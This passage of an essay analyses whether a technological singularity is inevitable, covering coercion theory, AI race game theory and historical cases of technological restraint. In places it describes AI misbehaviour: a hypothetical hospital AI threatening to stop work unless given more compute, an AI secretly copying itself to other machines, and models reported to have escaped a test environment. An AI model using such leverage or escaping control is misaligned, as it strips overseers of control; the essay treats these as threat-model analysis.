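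To threaten people is to propose making them worse off than some baseline if they refuse, whereas an offer involves no such proposal. A robber who demands a wallet proposes to hurt someone who would otherwise have walked home unharmed. A travel agent who asks for payment leaves a customer who refuses no worse off than before. The same words can express a threat or an offer, since a robber and a drug company might both, in effect, propose "your money or your life".

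Choosing the baseline can be difficult. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the victim prefers, which makes this proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard starting point for later work, used the moral baseline and added that the victim must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

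Almost all theorists agree that only a person or group, not circumstances, can coerce. To include AI, we have to add any system that pursues aims and can respond to what people do. Circumstances can still leave people without acceptable alternatives. In the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account, a worker whose only alternative is unemployment does not take a job voluntarily. De Jasay notes in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that Olsaretti's account does not require anyone to do the forcing, whereas coercion requires a coercer.

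Manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but, in the words of the philosopher Joseph Raz, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes him but finds no agreed definition of manipulation. Some philosophers define it as hidden influence, others as trickery, and others as pressure too weak to count as coercion.

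### Five hard cases

Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its claims staff with AI because its rivals have done so and now charge less. The rivals didn't coerce the managers, who may feel that they had no choice, because the rivals made no threat and may never have thought about them. This is a case of gradual integration because the managers want lower costs, not stronger AI. An AI company that trains a larger model because its rivals did is under similar pressure, but this is a case of human choice because the company knows what it is building.

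A government might give an AI control over its missile defences because an interceptor must launch within five seconds and an officer needs thirty to decide. This is a human choice because the ministers understood the decision and could have refused and accepted a weaker defence. If a hostile state had threatened to attack, that state may have coerced them, but the AI did not. The decision may become harder to undo each year as officers who know how to do the job retire. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to use AI in high-stakes settings, including some in defence, and to give it wider permissions. If twenty ministries each handed over one task, the result could be gradual integration, even though a minister had approved every step.

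Voters whom an AI persuades to give it more power are harder to classify, because much depends on how it persuades them. If it gives them true and relevant reasons, they have made a human choice, however unwise. If it lies to them, the case belongs to the AI coercion route, although few philosophers would say that the AI had coerced them. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a form of power that differs from persuasion, coercion and physical force. A warning that the economy will collapse unless they vote for the AI is information if it is true and the AI would play no part in the collapse, but a threat if the AI would cause it.

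The AI may not intend to manipulate anyone. A campaign could tell it to find messages that win votes, and it could settle on manipulative ones by trial and error. Some philosophers say that manipulation requires intent, while others would count an influence as manipulative if its designer took too little care over how it worked. The campaign's role matters more for telling the routes apart. If people set the goal and knew that winning would give AI more power, they chose the outcome, even if the voters did not. Voters who choose differently from us have not necessarily been manipulated. They can also still change their minds if the AI cannot interfere with the next election.

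A worker who needs a brain implant to keep a job faces pressure from an employer, not from an AI. Compared with what normally happens, the demand looks like a threat to a current employee, who can no longer keep the old terms, but like an offer to a new applicant. On the moral baseline, both cases depend on whether an employer may demand surgery at all. The philosopher David Zimmerman held that an offer is coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better. His example was an employer who pays a destitute islander a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat to leave. An employer who got rivals to refuse to hire anyone without an implant would be doing something similar.

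Maastricht University's *What is coercion?* (2025) describes a common view that free and coerced consent differ only in whether society accepts the pressure, but argues that some circumstances rule out genuine consent even if society accepts them. On the common view, workers who object to the first implants might be coerced, while their children, under the same pressure, would consent freely because implants had become normal. This seems to be a weakness of the view, since gradual integration could then turn coercion into consent just by making implants normal. Whether or not the workers are coerced, this is a case of gradual integration, because each employer and worker decides about one job and nobody decides to merge humanity with machines.

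The last case comes closest to Nozick's conditions. Suppose an AI that manages a hospital's drug supplies tells the managers that it will stop unless they give it more computing power. This is a threat when compared with what the hospital expects, which is that the AI will keep working. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought expectations were too unstable to serve as a baseline. In his example, which appears in the university handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead. If this means subtracting whatever the AI contributes, the baseline is a hospital without the AI's service, and the AI's demand is only an expensive offer.

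This result is hard to accept if the hospital dismissed its pharmacists years ago because the AI was so reliable. Joan McGregor's account handles the case better because it is based on bargaining power instead of a baseline. In her view, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, if it can influence whether something very bad happens to the weaker party, and if it takes advantage of both. The hospital could have prevented its dependence by keeping a second supplier or a few pharmacists on call, and its managers could then have refused the demand. Gradual integration made the hospital dependent, and only then could the AI coerce it.

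### What a claim of inevitability must prove

The claim that human choice makes the singularity inevitable requires that no feasible agreement between companies and states would hold for long enough. Showing that they compete, or that each has a reason to continue if the others do, is not enough to establish this. Researchers use models of AI races to examine whether such an agreement could hold.

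AI coercion depends on a longer chain of claims. AI systems able to coerce people must come to exist whatever people choose, they must want development to continue, and they must succeed against people who resist. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all three would have only about a 51% chance. The claim about motives is easy to overlook. Like the selfish machine that worried Good, an AI that seized power might not want a more intelligent successor, in which case people would lose control without a singularity.

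To argue that gradual integration makes the singularity inevitable, one has to show that nobody can stop the process, and the fact that nobody decided on it does not prove this. Critch and Russell note that small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health even though no one can taste the lead in a meal. Governments largely avoid the problem by regulating and testing food. They could do so because somebody measured the total, which no shopper could have done. Such a process is harder to stop if the damage is hard to measure, or if the people who would have to act depend on what causes it.

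The small steps must also lead to superintelligence. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion piece in the computing journal Communications of the ACM, warns that present practices encourage a drift towards an "automation singularity", in which uncaring machines subjugate people. It describes how automated companies and governments might bring this about without AGI. If so, the small steps could leave people powerless while machine intelligence remains far below the level that the core sense of "singularity" requires. Someone who argues that people will inevitably come to depend on AI would therefore still need to explain why AI keeps getting more intelligent.

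### Why coercion comes second

An AI can force people to continue developing AI only after somebody has made it strong enough to do so or put it in a strong enough position. Coercion by AI can therefore continue the process that leads to superintelligence but cannot begin it.

Stix and colleagues come close to this conclusion in their account of loss of control. They think it can happen only after society has reached a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could acquire enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause it. Something must then set it off, such as an AI that pursues the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction. They expect that, without strategic action, society will eventually reach this state and will then be highly unlikely to indefinitely avoid threats of losing control. But their forecast rests on people's incentives to develop and rely on AI.

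Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, criticises the tradition that follows Nozick for identifying coercion with pressure on the victim's will. Anderson looks instead at the coercer's power to enforce decisions. A coercer may create this power, as a robber does by picking up a gun, or may already have it, as a police officer does. An AI could create it by secretly copying itself onto other computers, or could already have it because people gave it control of a hospital's drugs.

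The hospital's AI need not be very intelligent to make a threat. An AI below the human level might coerce people if enough depended on it, so coercion could begin long before superintelligence, but in this example people still created the dependence. An AI might also become dangerous inside a laboratory before the public relied on it. The crucial decision would then be the one to train the model, and people might make it without knowing that it was their last chance. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July were very far from being able to force anyone to build their successors. In February, according to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control.

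Coercion may still be a serious danger, because it could take away people's ability to prevent the singularity. But someone who says today that AI coercion makes the singularity inevitable must also show that people cannot avoid building, or empowering, an AI that could coerce them. To show this, they need an argument from human choice or gradual integration.

### Does having several routes make the event more certain?

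Vinge was more confident because there were several ways to create superhuman intelligence, so if one failed, another might succeed. Suppose that human choice, AI coercion and gradual integration each have a 60% chance of producing a singularity by some date, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.6%.

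Safety engineers use the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "defence in depth", which means using several independent layers of protection. It compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together substantially reduce the risk of infection. Three independent safeguards that each fail 40% of the time would all fail at once only 6.4% of the time. But if they shared a power supply, one blackout could disable all three.

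Routes to the singularity can also fail together. Suppose that all three need the same condition, which has a 50% chance of being met, and that each has a 60% chance of success if it is. The chance of a singularity is then 0.5 × 93.6% = 46.8%. Adding more routes that need the same condition would never raise it above 50%.

The total falls partly because each route in this version has only a 30% chance overall. But the shared condition lowers the total even if each route's overall chance stays at 60%. If the condition has a 75% chance, each route must succeed 80% of the time when the condition holds, and the total is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2³) = 74.4%, still well below 93.6%.

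The routes could also be linked in a way that makes a singularity more likely. If a ban on building superintelligence led investors to put their money into AI for offices and hospitals, the failure of the human choice route would make gradual integration more likely, and the total probability could be higher than 93.6%. Knowing whether the links raise or lower the total requires evidence about how the routes affect each other, because multiplying their probabilities cannot show this.

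AI coercion depends on human choice, because people must first build an AI strong enough to coerce them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they build one, a 60% chance that they then willingly continue to superintelligence, and a 60% chance that the AI forces them to continue if they try to stop. The probability of reaching superintelligence is then 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 58.8%, compared with 42% without coercion. Coercion makes a large difference, but it cannot raise the probability above the 70% chance that people build such an AI.

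Vinge distinguished four routes by their technical means rather than by choice, coercion or integration. He wrote that all of them except the biological improvement of human intelligence depend on better computer hardware. If hardware had stopped improving, three of his four reasons for confidence would have disappeared together.

All three paths depend most clearly on advanced chips. AI companies need them to train stronger models, a coercive AI would need them to run and improve, and an economy that relied on AI would need them in very large numbers. Cutting off new chips would not stop development entirely, since companies could still use the chips they have and improve their software. A loss of capital would limit development less. A financial crash could stop companies from building the most expensive models, but businesses already saving money with AI would have reason to keep paying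 for it, and those payments could fund further development.

Governments could also refuse permission to train more powerful models. This would directly affect companies that intend to build superintelligence, but it would affect gradual integration more slowly. An insurer, for example, could go on automating its work with existing models, but if nobody trained better ones, AI would eventually stop getting more intelligent. A coercive AI would ignore the law if it could, but somebody would have to train it first. All three routes therefore depend on builders either getting permission at the start or evading the ban. If governments could enforce the ban everywhere, the singularity would not be inevitable for them as a group, however likely it was.

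## Human choice: the argument that competition leaves no way to stop

Even a ban that every government wanted would fail, according to Vinge. He wrote in 1993 that progress towards the singularity would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". He gave his reason in one sentence, which relies on at least four premises:

1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic.
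2. The advantage is so attractive that if one party gives up an advance, another will pursue it.
3. A ban therefore cannot stop an advance, and only affects who gets it first.
4. A series of such advances leads to the singularity, if the singularity is possible.

The premises about rivals are plausible for a government acting alone, but Vinge's conclusion is about all governments together. If they all enforced the same ban, the "someone else" who got the banned technology first would have to be a company or group that could hide from all of them, which would be hard while frontier AI is so expensive.

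Vinge's premise about competitive advantage is doubtful for the final advance, a machine far more intelligent than people. Better accounting software helps the firm that buys it, but Vinge also wrote that such a machine would not be people's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, whoever builds it gains no lasting advantage. Competitors would build it only if they expected to control it, or failed to notice that it differed from earlier advances.

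The cadets and staff at West Point reasoned much as Vinge did. Chalmers reports their consensus that the American government would not try to prevent AI above the human level, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. On this reasoning, such an AI would be risky for the United States if Americans built it, but far riskier if the Chinese did. Officers at a Chinese academy could argue the same way about America. Both countries would then continue, partly because each expected the other to, and both expectations would be correct.

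In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a broader claim called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture gives no date, so a delay of several centuries would not refute it. Bostrom still saw a use for policy, and recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them.

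### Selection by military and economic competition

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has tried to explain why competition would have such power over people's choices. He proposed a mechanism in a 2015 paper on technological determinism and restated it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025. Opponents of determinism say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe answers that military and economic competition "forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else uses it to gain an advantage. Once another society does, the rest must adopt it too or lose resources to that society.

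Dafoe thinks this selection happens at several levels. A few people can build whatever they like, but to spread their way of living they need resources, so they have to compete economically. Over longer periods, their society also has to survive its neighbours' armies and avoid ruining its environment. This would explain why historians who study individual decisions find choices everywhere, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe compares them to scientists who study water, where those who watch ripples attribute them to wind and thrown stones and may dismiss a colleague who says that the moon moves the sea.

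Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Japan kept to this for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated his cannons, and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

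Japan's case is good evidence that competition can overturn a society's choice, but it also shows how long this can take. The sea protected Japan, and two centuries passed before other countries arrived with overwhelming force. Perry also came from a country where the Japanese government could not enforce its policy. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would apply everywhere, so the pressure would have to come from somebody who broke it.

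The mechanism depends on how much competition there is. Dafoe says military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though politicians who warn of falling behind an adversary can still get reforms passed. *Technological Change and the International System* offers some evidence that the pressure varies. Across more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty key technologies over two centuries, the pace rose and fell in waves. The paper relates the pressure on states to the distribution of power among them.

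Selection also favours technologies that help their users survive, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would not. Normally, societies that adopt something ruinous decline and others learn from them. If a single mistake could ruin everybody, nobody would be left to learn. But people can learn without failing first. Dafoe mentions aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Governments that expect superintelligence to be ruinous could likewise decide against it beforehand, and competition would then give them a reason to agree as well as a reason to hurry.

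### The case from Mechanize

In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that the course of AI is inevitable (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who can choose a destination. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the stream.

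Barnett and his co-founders begin with examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and his co-founders estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

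Their other historical evidence is that isolated societies develop similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, used currency, and had a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Vertebrates and octopuses also evolved similar eyes independently. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies eventually find.

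Proponents of this argument accept that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but they say nuclear power has good substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge. They argue that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent it fail.

They argue that such advantages would come from AI that does whole jobs, not from AI that merely assists people. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. The same applies to almost every job, so in the long run companies and countries that keep people involved will lose to those that don't. If a task still needs a person for a tenth of the time it used to take, even a perfect tool can make that person only ten times as productive, while full automation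 has no such limit.

The claim about full automation covers AI research too, so it implies that AI will eventually improve AI without human help. Automating every job is still not the same as building superintelligence, and whether it leads to an intelligence explosion depends on the returns to research.

### Objections to the case

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to the essay point by point. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved or damned before they are born. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individuals to use, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it.

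Drago thinks the historical convergence is only partial. Barnett and his co-founders list the wheel among the inventions that civilisations arrived at independently, but people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys and never used them for transport, even though the Maya built a raised, paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow without one. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Large parts of the world never developed a state of their own.

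These examples are strong evidence against the claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose. They are weaker evidence against the claim about overwhelming advantages, because it isn't clear that wheelbarrows would have given the Aztecs a decisive advantage in war. The Aztecs also lost to invaders who had horses, steel and guns, as we would expect from Dafoe's mechanism.

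A list of famous inventions also makes simultaneous invention look more common than it is, because the list omits whatever nobody ever invented. In AI, similar discoveries at different companies are often not independent. *On Inevitability* points out that the leading companies all adopted the same methods in the same years, and that the few people able to advance the field keep moving between those companies.

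Drago's most general objection is that the thesis is unfalsifiable. If people don't develop a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that it offered no decisive advantage or that someone will develop it later. The objection is fair if they judge the advantage by what happened. They could make the thesis testable by naming a technology in advance, estimating its advantage independently, and giving a date by which somebody will have it. The essay does not do this for full automation, but it does make cloning a possible test. If there were still no human clones long after they would have given a country a clear edge, that would count against the thesis.

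Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised solar and wind power long before they could compete with coal, and they became cheap. The Apollo programme put people on the moon far sooner than markets would have. He regards modern AI as another example, because Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy might have been more profitable, and donors who expected no return founded OpenAI. He thinks general intelligence would be decades further off without such choices.

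If he is right about the decades, it was not inevitable in 2015 that superintelligence would arrive by 2040. Dafoe is less sure how much anyone can steer technology. To choose a better path, somebody has to identify two technologies that are feasible but not yet under development, and predict the distant effects of each. Investors are already looking hard for the next feasible technology. He also thinks that AI breakthroughs naturally become likely at particular times. Ideas about training neural networks had little effect while computing was expensive, but once it was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody was likely to find them.

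Instead of full automation, Drago proposes AI that learns one person's knowledge and values and works for that person, along with specialised systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He expects huge demand from people who want to keep their jobs, and thinks companies with many small customers will improve their products faster. But makers of automation can learn from their customers too. Drago also said that assistance was more useful than automation, but he said so in 2025, before Claude led any significant share of Anthropic's research.

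Finally, Drago asks why a company that believes automation is inevitable needs to recruit engineers to bring it about. Barnett and his co-founders' answer is that they want it sooner. They also accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. So if their argument is sound, full automation will arrive eventually, but the date will depend on human choice.

Other critics object that the essay treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. Societies have often learned to act together on a larger scale than before, and if people could do so worldwide, they could decide which technologies to develop. Competition between two villages, for example, ends or at least changes when a government can punish either for raiding the other. Competitive pressure therefore depends on conditions that can change, though this doesn't show that countries will learn to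 coordinate before superintelligence arrives.

### A game with two players

A simple game shows when competition would make stopping irrational. Suppose two states must each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 5 points from safer uses of AI. A state that builds alone gains 10 and the other loses 5. If both build, neither gets ahead and each scores 0. But if anyone builds, there is also a probability p of a disaster that costs each state 100 points. One state's expected scores are then:

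| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 5 | −5 − 100p |
| **Build** | 10 − 100p | −100p |

Leaving aside the risk of disaster, a state always gains 5 points by building rather than holding back. If the other state builds, the risk exists either way, so building is the better choice. If the other state holds back, building creates the risk, so it is better only if the expected loss, 100p, is less than 5 points, meaning p is below 5%.

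When p is below 5%, each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and score −100p, although each would have scored 5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's argument fits it well.

When p is above 5%, the game has two stable outcomes. Either both states hold back or both build, and neither can gain by changing its decision alone. If p is 10%, each state scores 5 if both hold back and −10 if both build. But a state that expects the other to build will build too, even if disaster is certain, because holding back alone would not prevent the disaster and would lower its score by another 5 points.

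The outcome depends on how much each state trusts the other to hold back. If p is the risk of disaster and q is the probability that the other state holds back, building gains a state 5 points but adds an expected loss of 100pq points, so holding back is better when pq is more than 5%. With a 10% risk of disaster, a state should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will. With a 25% risk, it needs to be more than 20% confident.

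*On Inevitability* answers the claim that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't by arguing that the Chinese can understand the danger as well as anyone. Mutual restraint is possible if both governments put the risk well above 5% and trust each other. But a government that puts the risk at 2% will build superintelligence regardless, and a rival that knows this will build it too, even if it puts the risk at 20%.

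More states make restraint harder. Suppose the same rule holds for a larger group, the risk is 25%, and each state thinks every other state has an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all the others hold back stays above the necessary 20% with up to sixteen states, and falls below it with seventeen.

Small changes to the rules can remove the trap. A guaranteed penalty of 6 points for any state that builds would make holding back the better choice in every case, even with no risk of disaster. A large enough increase in risk from racing would have the same effect. Suppose the risk is 10% when one state builds carefully and 20% when two race. A state whose rival builds would then do better to hold back, scoring −15 rather than −20.

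Repeated play can also help keep states in an agreement. With a 2% risk, a state that breaks the agreement gains 3 points in the first year. If the other state then builds too, the first state loses 7 points in every later year, compared with keeping the agreement. A state therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of playing another year is at least 30%. But if the first state to build superintelligence wins permanently, the other state can't punish it later.

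The 5% threshold is the gain from building alone (5 points) divided by the loss from a disaster (100 points). These scores are made up, so the threshold is not an estimate for the real world. For anyone who thinks human extinction is a thousand times as bad as getting ahead is good, the threshold should be far lower.

### What more detailed models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first AI and each can go faster by neglecting safety. It finds that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another, presumably because a team has more reason to cut corners when it sees that a rival is close. The model assumes that every team is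 trying to build AI, so it can be used to study how careful they will be but not whether they might all stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which states can choose a moratorium. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause to make development as safe as possible. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Unlike in the 2013 model, the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the benefit of winning, and it falls on both states, whichever one caused it.

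Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The model's formulas then imply that both states will race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value, each will pause whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, as in the simpler game, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. A pause becomes easier if defeat is less bad, since the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the loser keeps 30% of the prize.

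The problem is different in an unequal race, where one state would win, say, 88% of the time if both behaved alike. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it has no other way to catch up. The leading country's restraint would not be enough to stop the race, even though its leaders had judged their own interests correctly.

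Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's interest and may be closer than people assume. They argue that governments and experts increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since late 2023. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept building stronger models. The executives may have thought the risk worth taking, or they may have doubted that anyone else would stop.

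In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. The model therefore supports a delay for safety, but it cannot show that states would give up superintelligence altogether. A long enough delay would still disprove a claim that superintelligence will arrive by a particular date.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a gloomier model, which treats the timing of deployment as an investment decision. When the winner takes nearly everything, waiting has little value, and players in a "suicide region" deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it on average. Greater risk makes this region larger. In the simple game, greater risk also fails to deter a state when the other state builds, because it faces the same risk whether or not it builds too. Raising the risk worsens the outcome without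 changing the state's choice.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also warns that when rivals check one another's research under a treaty, the race slows during development but can become unstable near the end, when one side might break out and finish first. A treaty would therefore need a way to stop a breakout as well as detect one.

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how much better it is to win than to come second, and about what restraint achieves. If second place is nearly worthless and a state cannot reduce the danger by waiting, fear makes little difference. If the loser still does fairly well, or slower development lowers the overall risk, fear can make restraint in a state's own interest. Game theory cannot show which assumptions are correct, because that depends on facts about AI and politics.

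### Outcomes that everyone chose and nobody wanted

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states build although both would prefer that neither did. According to Dafoe, the French social theorist Jacques Ellul thought that people choose technology under coercion, because they need to be efficient. But a rival that only builds faster has made no threat, so the outcome still falls under the human choice route.

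It would be misleading to say that humanity chose superintelligence just because each government did. Each government could choose only between building and holding back alone, since holding back together required an agreement between the two. One test of whether a government really wants to build is whether it would sign a treaty that it trusted everyone to keep. If it would sign, it is trapped by the competition. A government that would refuse even then wants the technology for its own sake, or at least prefers the race to a halt.

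Some builders would refuse to stop even without competition. Barnett and his co-founders consider full automation desirable and want it sooner. Opponents would have to persuade or outvote them, and a treaty would have to bind companies as well as states. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single player, while real governments face elections and rival interests at home.

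### From pressure to a date

Competition clearly puts pressure on people who would like to stop. An argument that superintelligence by 2040 is therefore inevitable would also have to show that the states and companies able to build it could not reach an enforceable agreement in time, or that any agreement would break down before then.

Vinge does not show that competition makes stopping impossible, because he assumes that somebody will always be free to ignore a ban. Dafoe's mechanism allows for a two-century delay in Japan, though a country surrounded by ambitious neighbours would have had much less time. In the game theory, the same players can race or hold back, depending on what they fear and whom they trust. Barnett and his co-founders come closest to supplying the missing premise with their claim that attempts to prevent a technology fail if it offers quick, overwhelming advantages.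 That is a claim about history, and a few clear cases of people giving up such a technology would refute it.

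## Human choice: technologies that people have held back

People have held back many useful technologies, some for decades. Barnett and colleagues accept this, but think restraint fails when a technology would quickly give its adopters an overwhelming economic or military advantage. A counterexample must therefore be a technology that would soon have brought huge benefits to the people who held it back.

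### From cloning to the wheel

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human being. Many countries forbid human cloning, though no binding worldwide treaty does. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though either might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

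Barnett and his co-founders seem right that cloning has not had time to give anyone an advantage, since it became feasible only about one human generation ago. If a government had cloned its best scientists in 2000, the clones would only now be graduating, and they might not take after the originals.

Nuclear power has met more open resistance. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, traces this resistance from the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964 to Italy's referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to shut down its reactors. The list estimates that this restraint costs $1 billion to $10 billion and leads to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. But countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, as Barnett and his co-founders say. France built far more reactors than Italy and gained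 no great advantage over it.

Some people think nuclear weapons are the proper test of whether humans can hold back a technology, because nothing else does the same job and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas finds that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Some of the states that gave up their programmes did have a substitute, because a nuclear-armed ally protected them.

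Restraint by most states kept nuclear weapons rare but did not stop them from existing, which matters more for the singularity. Superintelligence would exist even if thirty countries chose not to build it and only one did. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a similar worry by comparing AI with nuclear power. People who fear nuclear waste probably think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. If so, regulating AI as effectively as nuclear power would not be enough.

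Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the late eighteenth century and did not fully lift its restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. The machines were valuable because they helped make Britain the leading industrial power. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, sailed to the United States having memorized the designs, and within a few years he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Barnett and his co-founders rightly count this as a failure to control technology, but Britain was using the machines as fast as it could and only wanted to keep them from others. The case shows that one country can't keep a profitable technology secret for long, but it is weak evidence about whether all countries could agree to do without one.

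The same is true of encryption. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given its agencies a way to read encrypted messages. These efforts collapsed within about five years, as the software, which anybody could copy for free, spread over the internet. Strong encryption was very valuable because businesses needed it to take payments online, but the government wanted to keep control of it and never proposed that everyone should give it up.

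People in Mesoamerica seem to have neglected the wheeled cart rather than deliberately held it back, since there is no record of a ruler or priest forbidding it. It is unclear how much labour wheels would have saved without draught animals. Such neglect is common. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. *Paths Untaken* adds that English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. These cases are evidence against the idea that people quickly develop whatever would be useful. However, neglect ends once people notice what they are missing, and investors have noticed AI, so these cases offer little hope to anyone who wants to stop it.

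People who think technology can't be stopped often cite the hand-weavers who resisted mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* describes this comparison and rejects its conclusion that sceptics of AI are equally hopeless. The textile workers lost partly because the state was against them. In 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to break knitting frames. The workers had no power and the government supported the technology, so their defeat doesn't show what would have happened if the government had opposed it too.

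### Restraint with trillions at stake

AI Impacts has identified geoengineering as a case with higher stakes, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, but most climate researchers considered it taboo for about thirty years. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Nobody has yet used the technology on a large scale, and small campaign groups have stopped even modest experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but it is hard to show this without experiments.

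So a social norm can hold back a technology worth trillions, even without a treaty. But one respected person ended the norm against research, and AI now has far too many researchers for a taboo on the whole subject to take hold.

Another case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts thinks this is partly because regulators take the blame if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. In an older example from Grace, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people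 a year worldwide.

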